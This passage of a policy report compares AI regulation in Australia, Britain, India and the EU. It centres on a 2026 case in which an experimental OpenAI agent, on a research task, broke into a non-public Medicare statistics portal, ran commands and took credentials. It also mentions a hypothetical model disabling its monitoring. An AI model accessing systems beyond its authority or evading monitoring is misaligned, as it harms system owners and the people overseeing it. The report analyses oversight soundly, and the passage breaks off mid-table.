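The rule makes clear who is in charge in most cases, which a voluntary forum cannot do, but it also produces some odd results. If OpenAI offered a health chatbot directly to Europeans, the AI Office would normally supervise it. If a small firm built an almost identical chatbot on OpenAI's model, a national authority would supervise the firm. Even if both chatbots gave a patient the same bad advice, the supervisor would depend on who built the product rather than on the danger.

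Article 75 also lets a national authority ask the AI Office to obtain information about an underlying model when the authority can't finish investigating a high-risk system without it. The office must pass on whatever it considers relevant within 30 days. With a similar procedure, the Therapeutic Goods Administration could have learned about the model behind the clinic's chatbot even though it had no power over the developer. This is probably the European arrangement that would help Australia most.

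### Dates and powers after the Omnibus

The EU published the Omnibus as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 on 24 July 2026, and it entered into force three days later, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The amendments strengthened the AI Office and gave the makers and users of many products more time to comply. The Slovenian regulator AKOS says in *Digital Omnibus Package on Artificial Intelligence adopted* that the amendments keep the Act's risk-based approach and mainly adjust deadlines and clarify which authority does what. In *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm DLA Piper likewise rejects the idea that the EU suspended the Act or deregulated AI wholesale.

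Providers of new general-purpose models have had duties under the Act since August 2025, and those whose models were already on the market have until August 2027 to comply. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to enforce these duties with the powers and fines described earlier. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* reports that the amendments also introduce new regulatory sandboxes, where companies can test AI under official supervision.

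The most demanding rules for products take effect much later. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the Omnibus moved the deadline for stand-alone high-risk systems with sensitive purposes, such as choosing whom to hire, to 2 December 2027. The deadline for high-risk AI in products that already need safety approval, such as many medical devices, moved to 2 August 2028. The amendments also ban some further uses of AI and let companies process certain personal data to look for bias.

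The delay weakens the procedure for sharing information about models, because authorities use it when investigating high-risk systems and will conduct few such investigations until the high-risk duties apply. For now, a European patient who uses a dangerous health chatbot must therefore rely mainly on medical-device, consumer and data protection law, as a patient in Australia or Britain does.

The EU's early record is mixed. It has created enforceable duties for frontier developers, which Britain has discussed since 2024 without adopting. But many member states missed the August 2025 deadline for naming their national authorities, and the EU had to postpone the high-risk rules partly because the technical standards companies needed were not ready. By December 2026, the AI Office had held its strongest powers for four months, too short a time to judge whether it will use them well. Reynolds'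 fear that compulsory rules drive developers away should become easier to assess as the Office uses those powers.

Alex Sobel, the Labour MP who chairs the Joint Committee on Human Rights, said in September that no country had an approach to AI that was "fit for purpose". That may be harsh on the European Union's system, which has barely begun, but no country or bloc has yet shown good results on both upstream risks and downstream harms.

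### The four arrangements compared

Britain has the most convincing evidence on frontier testing, and the EU has the strongest powers. So far, the EU's experience doesn't show that a government must choose between skilled testers who depend on goodwill and a regulator that developers avoid. Britain's own MPs want to keep the institute and add legal powers to it.

The systems differ less in how they treat harm to people who use AI. All of them leave most of this work to existing regulators or national authorities, and a gap in a regulator's remit remains until the law changes. Britain's experience is a warning for Australia. Three years of shared principles, published strategies and voluntary cooperation improved the regulators' understanding of AI, but in 2026 parliamentary committees were still finding the same kinds of gap that the Ada Lovelace Institute found in 2023.

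The design of the central body matters most where regulators overlap. The EU assigns cases by a rule, which is quick but sometimes arbitrary. Britain lets regulators settle overlaps among themselves, which suits the four that belong to the forum but does little for the rest. India has a group of ministries with authority over policy, but it does not include the main regulators. Australia's institute can pass on information and track what happens to it. The table shows the position in early December 2026, except for the Australia column, which shows the December 2025 design, before the government announced a regulator for frontier AI.

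| Question | Australia (December 2025 design) | United Kingdom | India | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests frontier models? | The AI Safety Institute, with the developer's consent for access before release | The AI Security Institute, also by consent | The AI Safety Institute has the technical role; how much frontier testing it does is unclear | Developers must test the most capable models; the AI Office can evaluate them too |
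| Who handles harms in use? | Sector regulators and portfolio agencies | At least 13 existing regulators, guided by five principles | Ministries and sector regulators, guided by seven principles | National authorities for most systems; the AI Office for many products built on the same company's model |
| Who resolves overlaps? | The institute shares information and tracks responses, but ministers must settle disputes | Four regulators cooperate in a voluntary forum; a new Cabinet committee can coordinate ministers | A group of ministries coordinates policy, without the main sector regulators as members | Article 75 assigns many cases; the AI Office can obtain model information for national authorities |
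| What can anyone compel? | Regulators can use existing powers; the institute has none | Regulators can use existing powers; the institute has none, though a bill may add powers over AI security | Regulators can use existing powers; the guidelines add none | The AI Office can demand documents and access, order changes and fine model providers; most high-risk duties for products start in 2027 and 2028 |

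## What did the 2026 Medicare portal breach show about coordination?

Australia's arrangement had its first serious test in June 2026, when an OpenAI agent entered a government website without permission. *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (The Straits Times, 2026) describes it as the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. The agent appears to have done little direct harm, but the news took three months to reach the officials responsible for dealing with such events.

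### What the agent did

OpenAI was training and testing an experimental model that it did not intend to release and that lacked the full safeguards of its public products. According to the company's statement, reported in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026), one task was to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victorian communities. OpenAI expected the model to use published statistics, but the model had trouble finding them.

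In the early hours of 19 June, Australian time, the agent tried and failed to reach non-public data at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a federal statistics agency. It then got into the non-public side of the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, which publishes figures on Australia's universal health insurance scheme. Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, runs the site. The agent ran commands, copied internal files and wrote new ones in search of the spending figures. Prime Minister Albanese dated the breach to 18 June, which it still was in the United States.

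OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen anyone's medical records. Albanese called the incident "minor" for personal privacy but still serious, according to *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), an article on Bot Mutiny, a website that follows AI incidents. OpenAI's agents had also retrieved information from the Victorian Department of Health and the New South Wales Bureau of Crime Statistics and Research.

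### Where the 92 days went

On 23 November the minister for government services, Katy Gallagher, tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament at the request of Senator Fatima Payman. The dates in the table come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which bases its timeline on those documents.

| Stage | Dates in 2026 (Australian time) | Delay | Whose delay |
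|---|---|---|---|
| From the breach to OpenAI's internal record of it | 19 June to 12 August | 54 days | OpenAI |
| From that record to OpenAI's email to Services Australia | 12 August to 10 September | 29 days | OpenAI |
| From the email's arrival to the first reading | 2.42am on 10 September to 2.12pm on 11 September | 35½ hours | Services Australia |
| From the first reading to confirmation of the weakness | 11 to 15 September | 4 days, including a weekend | Services Australia |
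| From confirmation to word reaching the AI Safety Institute, the Prime Minister's office and the National Cyber Security Coordinator | 15 September to about 19 September | About 4 days | Services Australia, and possibly the Australian Signals Directorate |

OpenAI was responsible for 83 of the 92 days, or about 90%. For most of that time, the company didn't know what its agent had done. It found out through a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", which it started after its agents breached Hugging Face, an AI platform, in July. The security team had recorded the Medicare incident by 12 August, possibly earlier, so the first delay may be slightly shorter than 54 days and the second slightly longer than 29.

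The 29-day delay is harder to excuse. During that time, OpenAI knew that a government website had a weakness and Services Australia didn't, so anyone else who found the weakness could have used it.

The government was responsible for nine days of the delay. Responsibility within government is less clear for the last four days than for the first five, because Services Australia told the Signals Directorate on 15 September, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026). From then on, two agencies knew about the breach, but the body the government had set up to understand advanced AI did not.

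### Why the warning moved slowly

OpenAI sent a five-paragraph warning to an inbox where members of the public report security problems, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which draws on Guardian reporting. OpenAI described the problem as a "security vulnerability", and Services Australia treated it as one. Staff checked whether the flaw was real, started to fix it and looked for damage. On 14 September the agency's security chief gave colleagues "an initial heads-up" about a potential vulnerability.

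These were reasonable steps for a software flaw. But the email also reported that the company's own AI model had found the flaw and used it without being told to. The recipients therefore also needed to know why the model had done this and what other systems it had accessed.

OpenAI made the same mistake. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told the parliamentary committee on AI on 6 October that staff had been "thinking about this as a technical situation" and had wanted to reach their technical counterparts. White's *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* reports that Kwon apologised and said OpenAI should have told government officials directly.

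The email also made the breach look less serious than it was. OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence of access to credentials, the passwords and keys that let someone into a system. Less than three weeks later, the company publicly listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. An intruder may be able to return with stolen credentials, so a security team that believed the email had less reason to hurry.

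The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) ran a rapid review of the government's handling of the breach. PM&C's *Terms of Reference*, dated 24 September, name its partners in the review as the National Cyber Security Coordinator, the Signals Directorate, the AI Safety Institute and Services Australia. The government later added the Office of AI. Several of these bodies were therefore reviewing their own conduct, which is a reason to read the review's praise more cautiously than its criticism.

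PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* found that the government had designed and tested its procedures well for malicious attacks, but that they were "not designed to identify and respond to novel incidents of this kind". Officials were unsure whether this was a new kind of incident, so they did not consider its wider implications for policy and regulation early on.

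The finding is plausible because the breach looks minor by the usual tests of severity. A team that handles attacks wants to know who the intruder is, whether the intruder is still inside and what personal data is missing. On 11 September, the intruder appeared to be a well-known American company that was no longer inside and had taken no personal data. By those measures, the case could wait until Monday. But for someone who studies AI safety, it was alarming that a model had broken into a system to answer a question about skin medicines and that its developer had taken 54 days to notice, even if the agent had taken nothing.

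### What a better hub could have fixed

If federal agencies had been required to tell the AI Safety Institute on the day they learned that an AI system had acted without authorisation, the institute would have known about the breach on 11 September, about eight days sooner. The institute already had a team to handle messages from the rest of government. But the National AI Plan had asked regulators to report gaps in laws, and its reporting arrangements did not obviously cover an agency like Services Australia, whose own website an AI agent had entered.

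The rule works only if security staff recognise such an event. An alert from the Signals Directorate's cyber security centre, *Risks of AI misalignment to Australian organisations*, advises organisations on misalignment, which is when an AI system pursues aims or takes actions its makers did not intend. Adding one question to the form staff use to sort incoming reports might do as much good: did an AI system do this without a person telling it to?

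If the institute had been involved earlier, it might also have asked OpenAI better questions. Its specialists would probably have asked what the model's instructions were, why nobody had stopped it and which other systems it had reached. The last question would have been useful because OpenAI's August review had already identified activity involving three other Australian bodies.

In its email, OpenAI had offered to brief the agency's security teams and provide supporting evidence. Services Australia first contacted the company for details twelve days later, on 22 September, according to the Guardian's account in Bot Mutiny. This was the easiest of the government's delays to avoid, because nobody in the government needed new powers to ask for the details.

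Other parts of the nine days had little to do with AI. Services Australia's security operations centre works around the clock, but the agency checked the inbox only once a day, and the email arrived at 2.42am and missed that day's check. In *Management of cyber security incidents*, a 2024 audit, the Australian National Audit Office concluded that Services Australia was not well placed to keep operating or recover after a significant incident. GovTech Review's *Some agencies unprepared for a significant cyber incident* (2024) reports that the auditors rated the agency's arrangements "partly effective". The audit did not predict a slow reply to an email, but it suggests that the agency's weaknesses, which an AI hub could not have repaired, were older than the AI problem.

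A federal hub would also have had limited influence over the two state bodies. PM&C's review covers the Australian Government's own arrangements, so New South Wales and Victoria would have to adopt a similar reporting rule or agree to share the federal one.

Perfect routing would have saved at most nine of the 92 days. Saving them would have made little difference in this case because the agent had left the portal in June. If an agent were still moving through government systems when the warning arrived, the same nine days could be the most harmful part of the delay.

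### OpenAI's silence and the law

No improvement inside the government could have shortened the 83 days before the email. OpenAI says it waited because it wanted to give agencies a full account. *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) quotes the company as saying, "We should have shared preliminary findings sooner". Wanting to check the facts is understandable, but it doesn't explain why the email was so short and went to a public inbox.

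OpenAI had better contacts in government. Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, met its chief executive, Sam Altman, in September and said afterwards that Altman had not mentioned the breach. On 16 September OpenAI disclosed six new safety incidents and a process for reporting safety problems internally (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*), but it had not made the Medicare breach public when Albanese announced it a week later. Text messages in the tabled documents show that government staff worried OpenAI might announce the breach before they were ready.

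Australia had no AI-specific law requiring the company to report that its software had entered someone else's computer, and the country's general reporting rules mostly apply to the organisation that suffers a breach. Under the Privacy Act, an agency or company must notify the privacy regulator and the people affected when a breach of personal information it holds is likely to cause serious harm. Services Australia held the information in this case but apparently lost no personal details, so the incident probably did not trigger that duty. Operators of critical infrastructure must likewise report cyber incidents that affect their own assets.

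Australia's privacy commissioner, Carly Kind, told an online event that AI companies calling for more regulation may not know "the extent to which they are regulated already", and that existing cyber security frameworks are directly relevant to frontier developers. Her warning is fair as it applies to how these companies should secure and control their systems, but it doesn't show that OpenAI had a duty to tell Services Australia what it found in August.

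Criminal law did not fill the gap either. OpenAI will not face criminal penalties over the incident, according to the Guardian's reporting in Bot Mutiny.

### What the review recommended

The government published the review's 18 recommendations on 10 November and accepted all of them, but released the findings later. The third, which is the most relevant to OpenAI's silence, is that the government consider mandatory, time-bound reporting of AI safety problems, including misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents caused by agents. EconoTimes pointed out that it creates no duty and sets no start date. The government has since said that compulsory reporting will be part of the AI law it plans for 2027, alongside the new frontier AI regulator.

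If such a duty had given OpenAI three days from its internal record of 12 August, Services Australia would have heard by 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did, and could have fixed the weakness that month. The duty wouldn't have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI noticed the activity. To shorten that delay, a law would have to require developers to monitor their own experiments. OpenAI says it has added monitoring that would now detect this kind of activity and call in staff for urgent review. It has also blocked live internet access in the research environments involved, so its models work from stored copies of web pages.

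In their fourth recommendation, the reviewers asked the government to explore protections for developers and others who disclose incidents and near misses that companies might prefer to keep to themselves. These would be similar to the existing "Limited Use" rules, which restrict what officials may do with information that a company volunteers about a cyber incident. The failed attempt on the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare was a near miss. OpenAI decided that it did not meet the company's standard for disclosure because the activity "seemed consistent with public access". Yet the agent had tried to get past access controls there shortly before it succeeded at Services Australia. A government could learn a lot about a model from a pattern of failed attempts before one succeeds.

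Companies will report more if officials can't use the reports against them, but a regulator may then hold good evidence of negligence that it can't use. One way around this is to protect what a company reports promptly and voluntarily while keeping penalties for late or false reports. PM&C seems to want some protection and some penalties, since the review also calls for "meaningful consequences for harmful conduct". Its eighth recommendation is that officials consider a criminal offence for developers that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harm by their models.

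The reviewers concluded that technical agencies and the National Cyber Security Coordinator need to share information more quickly so that senior officials can respond to incidents of wide public interest. They also asked the agencies in charge of national crisis plans to work out how AI could change the hazards those plans cover and to propose changes by the end of 2026. This is sensible because the next incident may not look like a cyber incident. If an AI system disrupted a power grid, energy officials would notice first, and they may know even less than Services Australia did about whom to call.

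The AI Safety Institute has a modest role in these plans. The reviewers asked it to consider what capacity it needs for technical research and model evaluation. If it also has to receive incident reports from every agency and developer, it will need staff who can respond at short notice, including at weekends, which would be difficult on its current budget.

### Cooperation after the breach became public

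PM&C judged OpenAI's timing and method of disclosure "inadequate" but its later engagement constructive. Albanese told reporters on 29 September that the company had been very constructive and open since the breach came to light, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026). By then OpenAI had published an apology, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), which promised to help develop practical ways for developers and governments to identify and disclose such incidents. The company also offered money for cyber defence and a local response task force. Kwon told the committee a week later that OpenAI now reported security incidents immediately and was introducing a system to intervene when its agents prove capable of unauthorised actions.

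This is some evidence that voluntary cooperation can work once a government knows what to ask about, but much weaker evidence that companies will volunteer bad news. Most of the cooperation came after the breach was public. OpenAI had also been slow before, in July, when it took five days to confirm its part in the Hugging Face breach after Hugging Face made the attack public.

The reviewers still want close relations with frontier developers, and their first recommendation includes staff exchanges and work with OpenAI's task force. Personal contacts would help route reports, since a researcher who knows someone at the institute is less likely to write to a public inbox. The second recommendation is to encourage these companies to put research, training and safety work in Australia, so that the government has more leverage over them. This could also give the companies leverage over the government,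 which may hesitate to punish a company for a late report if it wants that company's investment.

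## What would Australia's planned AI regulator change?

Australia's planned AI regulator would require developers of frontier models to do several things that the AI Safety Institute can now only request, such as opening their models to outside testers and reporting incidents quickly. The government announced the regulator on 10 November 2026 but has not yet established it. *Federal government announces new AI safety regulator, new requirements* (So, 2026) incorrectly says that it had. By early December there was no bill, and the government planned more consultation before drafting one, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Advances Planned AI Safety Regulator After Medicare Access Incident* (2026).

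### The July standards

The regulator grew out of a policy that at first had little to do with model safety. On 15 July 2026 the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced mandatory Australian AI Standards and created the Office of AI in his department to coordinate their design. According to *Australian AI Update*, a note by the law firm White & Case, the standards are meant to bring the economic, social, national security and environmental sides of AI into one framework. The definite commitments were about data centres and copyright. Operators of large data centres would have to underwrite new power supplies, pay for their own grid connections and generate more energy than they use. Developers could not train AI on Australian works unless the artist controlled the use and price.

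White & Case, a law firm, concluded that the government now thought AI needed "purpose-built regulation". That was a fair reading of its intentions, but nothing in the July commitments would have stopped a model from breaking into a website. Baker McKenzie, another law firm, noted that the scope and content of the standards "remain to be developed". The November announcement filled in the part on safety. According to So, the government plans to put the new safety duties in the same legislation as the rules on data centres and copyright. If disagreement in Parliament over copyright, a far more divisive subject, delays the legislation, it will also delay the duty to report incidents.

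The Office of AI will also "unlock AI training in Australia", according to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's page on the office. The officials who coordinate the rules for frontier companies are therefore also trying to attract those companies. Governments often combine these two tasks, but the combination is a good reason not to put the regulator in the same office.

### The six obligations

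The government proposed six obligations for frontier AI companies, which it defines as developers of the most technologically advanced models, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026). Only short descriptions of the obligations exist so far, and the eventual bill may be narrower or wider.

A company would have to maintain security controls at every stage of a model's development and deployment. It might have to protect the model from theft, for example, and keep an agent in training off the live internet. Covering development is important because OpenAI never meant to release the model behind the Medicare breach, so a law limited to products on sale would not have applied to it. At present the institute can ask a laboratory how it confines its experiments, but it can't inspect the arrangements or insist on better ones. OpenAI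 tightened its controls after the breach but is free to loosen them.

Companies would also have to identify and manage serious risks from their models. A developer that found its model was very good at hacking might have to limit who could use it. The institute can already test a model for such abilities and warn the developer, but the developer may disagree and do nothing. If "serious" covers only disasters, a model's tendency to advise rest before asking about diabetes probably won't count, even though the same flaw could reach patients through hundreds of products.

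A duty to report incidents rapidly would give the government the kind of information that OpenAI held for 29 days before it wrote to Services Australia. The institute can ask laboratories to report problems, but each laboratory decides which ones to report. The Associated Press reports that the duty would extend to "misaligned behavior" that conflicts with a developer's intentions. Read literally, that includes every time a model in training takes a shortcut its developer didn't want, and such reports could overwhelm a regulator. The law will need a threshold for reporting, perhaps unauthorised access to someone else's system, and a deadline, since "rapid" could mean hours or weeks.

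The obligation to allow independent evaluation would change the institute's own work the most. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that officials said the institute would carry out these evaluations. The government hasn't said whether the obligation would cover tests before release or with the safeguards switched off, which now need the developer's consent. If it covers neither, the institute will gain very little. The obligation also only requires companies to permit a test, and none of the six announced obligations expressly lets the regulator delay a release when the results are alarming. To delay one, the regulator would probably have to argue that the company had failed to manage a serious risk.

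Maintaining and publishing a safety and security framework would take the leading developers little extra work, because most of them already publish documents on how they test models and when they would withhold one. The institute can read these documents and suggest improvements. A legal duty would stop a company from withdrawing its framework and would also apply to rivals that have never written one. But a company could satisfy a duty to publish with vague promises, unless the law also lets the regulator reject a poor framework or penalise a company for ignoring its own.

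Companies would also have to respond to updated standards and rules as the technology changes. If officials issued a new standard on supervising AI agents, for instance, developers would have to change their practices to meet it. The institute can publish advice on new dangers today, but nobody has to follow it. The obligation would help address the problem that an act written for the models of 2027 may not fit those of 2029 well. But companies would have to accept rules that nobody has written yet, so the act should specify who may write them and how much notice companies will get.

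The European Union already has frontier safety duties similar to those Australia plans, and the power to enforce them, so Albanese exaggerates when he calls Australia "a first mover in this space" in The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026). The similarity helps Australia, because a company that complies in Europe has little reason to abandon the Australian market over similar rules.

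### What the government has not settled

It is unclear exactly which companies the law would cover. "Most advanced" is a relative term, so a developer might drop out of the group when its rivals overtake it, even if its model is as capable and widely used as before. A fixed threshold for computing power, like the EU's, is easier to apply but goes out of date. The duties would apply to frontier companies operating in Australia, according to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026). An overseas developer with no Australian office that lets anyone download its model may or may not count as "operating" there. The small firm behind the clinic's chatbot would almost certainly be outside the law.

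The government has promised "significant" penalties without giving amounts. Bot Mutiny quotes AI researcher Toby Walsh, from the Guardian, arguing that AI companies are so wealthy that "it's almost impossible to fine them enough". He wants the people in charge to be criminally liable. A fine set as a share of global revenue, like the one in the digital duty of care, would partly address this objection because it grows with the company's revenue. It might still fail to deter a company that expects to earn far more by releasing a model before its competitors.

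Criminal liability is a separate proposal from the six obligations. The rapid review asked officials to consider criminal penalties for egregious breaches of regulation and an offence of failing to prevent harm. That offence would be a world first, according to Dynamic Business' *Australia could be first to criminalise AI companies that cause harm*. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said it should never be possible to argue that "someone didn't know the computer was loaded". Albanese gave no direct answer when reporters asked whether the Medicare breach would have broken the proposed laws. Notification took 29 days, which probably would have broken the duty to notify rapidly.

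The government has also left open where the regulator will sit. It could be a separate agency with its own head and legal protection from ministers, or, like the institute, a branch of a department. A branch would be quicker to set up. But the industry department's aim is economic growth, and the prime minister's department now contains the office that is trying to attract AI companies. A minister in either department could have a reason to be lenient with a company that was about to build a large data centre. A separate agency would be better protected from that pressure, though it would still depend on the government for its budget.

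The timetable is uncertain too. In July the government expected to bring the AI Standards legislation to Parliament in early 2027, but that was before it added a regulator and six safety duties. EconoTimes reported on 20 November that there was no legislative timetable. A bill in early 2027 is still possible, but the duties would probably start later. The digital duty of care takes effect about a year after its passage, and with a similar delay, frontier companies would have no enforceable duties until 2028.

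The latest formal step is the final report of Parliament's Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, published in late November with more than 40 recommendations, none of which is law. Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI* reports that the committee wants a permanent parliamentary committee on AI alongside the proposed regulator. That would be useful because members of parliament could question the regulator in public if it seemed reluctant to act.

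### Who would do what

The table combines the roles that existing bodies have with those the government has announced. The overlaps are likely but unconfirmed, since there is no bill to check them against.

| Body | Role | Likely overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Office of AI | Coordinates the design of the AI Standards | With the institute and the regulator, over who updates the standards once they are law |
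| AI Safety Institute | Advises agencies and tests models; would carry out the independent evaluations | With the regulator, over which risks are serious |
| Planned AI regulator | Would enforce the six obligations and penalise frontier companies | With cyber agencies over incidents, and with sector regulators over frontier companies' own products |
| Australian Signals Directorate and National Cyber Security Coordinator | Respond to cyber incidents and coordinate other agencies | With the regulator and the institute, when an AI agent breaks into a system |
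| Sector regulators | Enforce medical, financial, privacy, consumer and online safety law | With the regulator, when a fault in a product comes from a frontier model |

Incident reports are the most obvious place where the agencies' aims can conflict. If another agent broke into a government website, the Signals Directorate would want to treat it as an intrusion, the institute would want to study the model, and the regulator would want to know whether the developer had broken the law. A developer might report to the Signals Directorate first and then argue that the "Limited Use" rules on volunteered information stop the regulator from using the report against it. Sending all reports to a single address, with copies to each agency, would remove the incentive to choose the friendliest agency. The law would also need to limit what the agencies could keep, because an incident report may include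 what users typed to a chatbot.

Products made by frontier developers could fall under several regulators at once. If OpenAI's ChatGPT Health counted as a medical device in Australia, the Therapeutic Goods Administration could demand evidence that it was safe, while the AI regulator could demand that OpenAI manage serious risks in the model. If the same chatbot encouraged children to become emotionally dependent on it, the eSafety Commissioner could also intervene. The three regulators might then ask for different changes to the same model. The announced plan has no rule about which of them would lead, whereas the EU's Article 75 settles many such cases in advance.

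### Should the tester and the enforcer be the same body?

Officials have said the institute would test models and the regulator would punish companies. The government could instead put both functions in one agency, as the EU has done with its AI Office.

A single agency would share information more easily. The person who found a dangerous ability in a model could explain it to the lawyer preparing the case, without a formal request between agencies or an argument about who may see confidential results. One agency would also suit a country with few specialists in testing frontier models, because a separate regulator would have to borrow the institute's staff or compete with it for the same people.

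The main argument for separating testing from enforcement is that companies may tell a tester less if it can punish them. An engineer might mention to a tester that a new model had tried to switch off its own monitoring, but the company's lawyers would advise against saying so if it could lead to a fine. British officials have the same worry about their institute.

A legal right to evaluate models would weaken this argument but not remove it. Even if the government can make a company hand over a model, it can't easily make the company's staff point out where the problems are, and that advice can save testers weeks of work.

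For separation to protect companies' candour, there must also be limits on what the institute passes to the regulator. Companies would treat the two as one body if the institute had to share everything. But if it were barred from sharing anything, the regulator might fine a company for a late report without learning of a much worse problem that the institute knew about.

In its rapid review, PM&C wanted "collaboration and accountability" to "work together", and modelled this on the government's close cooperation with industry on cyber security. The comparison is imperfect because a company that reports a cyber attack is usually the victim, whereas a developer that reports a misbehaving agent may be responsible for the damage and so has more to lose by being honest. The reviewers seem to have recognised this, since they wanted the cooperation to be backed by legal requirements to share detailed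 information promptly.

The split that officials described is probably the better choice, provided the law sets out what information the two bodies share. The institute could automatically send the regulator the results of compulsory evaluations, but withhold any further information a company volunteered unless it revealed a serious danger. There is little evidence from abroad, because the EU's combined office has had its full powers for only a few months and Britain has a separate tester but no frontier regulator for it to work with.

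### Reactions and the government's replies

The trade unions were the most enthusiastic. In *Unions strongly welcome PM’s AI safety regulator and regulation*, the Australian Council of Trade Unions (ACTU) backed both the new protections and a dedicated body to enforce them. It had opposed delaying mandatory rules in 2025.

According to So, an OpenAI spokesperson told the Australian Financial Review that the company would work with the government on drafting the legislation. The company's experience could help officials write a workable definition of an incident. But supporting a law is easier before anyone has named the penalties, and OpenAI has an obvious interest in a high threshold for reporting.

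Anna-Maria Arabia, chief executive of the new Australian Council on AI Strategy, thought the standards would improve security but said the regulator would be effective only if Australia joined the frontier AI supply chain. She wanted the country to attract the computing power used for training, and said its copyright licensing arrangements were the main obstacle. Arabia is right that local data centres would be easier to inspect than those overseas. The government also has some leverage through access to Australian customers, because the announced duties apply to companies operating in Australia, wherever they train their models.

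The government wants more AI training in Australia, but it has continued to rule out a copyright exemption that would let developers mine Australian works for data. The parliamentary committee took a similar position. It wanted creators to be paid, and Telecompaper's *Australian AI committee backs data centre investment and local compute* reports that the committee supported training frontier models in Australia, with conditions on the companies involved.

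Albanese responds to companies' fear of regulation by saying that they need public trust, or "social licence", to operate at all. The government also says that clear rules will help attract investment. The local opposition to data centres that The Straits Times describes gives these arguments some support, but nobody has published an estimate of what the six duties would cost companies. Eleven months earlier, the same government had put mandatory guardrails on hold, partly to avoid discouraging investment.

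Prins Ralson, chief executive of the Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked who would test the models and investigate incidents: "Where are those people in the plan?" The society wants the government to set capability requirements for the people doing this work. The institute would struggle to meet such requirements on its present budget, because it would have to evaluate every frontier company's models while still advising sector regulators on everything else.

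## Where should the line between upstream risks and downstream harms fall?

If a regulator has power over frontier companies, it matters more which risks count as upstream. Those risks may go to people who can give orders to developers, while the rest will stay with health, consumer and other sector regulators. The word "upstream" is a poor guide to which risks belong where, because people use it in two ways.

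### Two meanings of "upstream"

"Upstream" can describe a company's place in the value chain. A model's developer, for example, is upstream of the firm that builds a chatbot on the model. The word can also describe a cause of harm that arises early, while someone is building or training a system. The National AI Plan defines upstream risks by their cause, but the planned regulator's duties would depend on the company's place in the value chain.

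The same problem can be upstream in one sense and downstream in the other. Suppose the firm behind the clinic's chatbot trains the model further on old call-centre transcripts, in which staff rarely asked callers about their medicines, and the chatbot stops asking too. The cause is upstream because it happened in training, but the firm is downstream because it bought the model from someone else. The planned regulator would probably have no authority over the firm.

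An upstream developer can also cause downstream harm. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) gives the hypothetical example of a developer that uses its own powerful model to make money on the financial markets. If the trading hurts other investors, the harm comes from how the model is used, and a financial regulator would understand it better than someone who tests models.

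Whether a company is upstream or downstream also depends on where the chain starts. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) starts it with chip makers, cloud providers and data suppliers, and treats rules for model developers as downstream. A duty on OpenAI would therefore be downstream in the paper's scheme but upstream in the Australian government's.

An unclear boundary between models and systems puts duties on the wrong party, duplicates compliance work and leaves gaps in enforcement, according to *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026). The EU avoids some of these problems by basing a company's duties on the work it does. A downstream company that substantially modifies a high-risk system legally becomes its provider (*Law at the Speed of AI*, 2026). A similar Australian rule could cover the firm that retrained its chatbot on call-centre transcripts.

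### Four tests for assigning a risk

Four questions about a risk are more useful than asking whether it is upstream.

The prevention test places the duty on the party that can prevent the harm at the lowest cost, which lawyers call the "least-cost avoider". Curl and Rozenshtein apply the idea to a system that gives a user false medical information, and accept that reasonable people will disagree about who the least-cost avoider is. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) suggests also considering who has the resources to put the harm right afterwards. A two-person chatbot firm may be the best party to add a safety instruction but unable to compensate even one badly injured patient. That is a good reason to make the firm carry insurance, but a weak reason to move the duty to a company that can't edit the instruction.

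Under the information test, the line depends on who knows enough to act. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) points out that developers know how their models tend to fail but not how people will use them, while users know their own plans but may not know the model's weaknesses. Companies may also see little of the supply chain beyond the firms they have contracts with. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) follows earlier researchers in calling this limit an "accountability horizon". The law can change who has information. *Acting with AI* (2026) proposes that if a company controlled the logs and failed to keep good ones, a court should treat this as evidence of a design defect and could make the company disprove its fault.

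The setting test is whether the harm depends on where and how people use the system. Sexual images of children are harmful whoever asks for them, so a developer can block them everywhere. Curl and Rozenshtein think such cases are rare, because the same skill produces phishing emails and honest marketing copy. They also warn that rules early in the chain are blunter. When the harm depends on the setting, people who know the setting should normally make the rule.

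The reversal test is whether anyone can undo the problem after release. A company that runs a model on its own computers can correct it or suspend a user's account, but a company that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, can't recall the copies. Someone then has to look for the danger before release, when usually only the developer has the model. Even if a developer can reverse a release, the injury it causes may be permanent. For example, a developer may withdraw a bad update within hours, but that won't help a patient who has already followed the model's advice.

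### The tests in five cases

| Case | Who can prevent it most cheaply? | Who has the information? | Does the setting matter? | Can anyone undo it after release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
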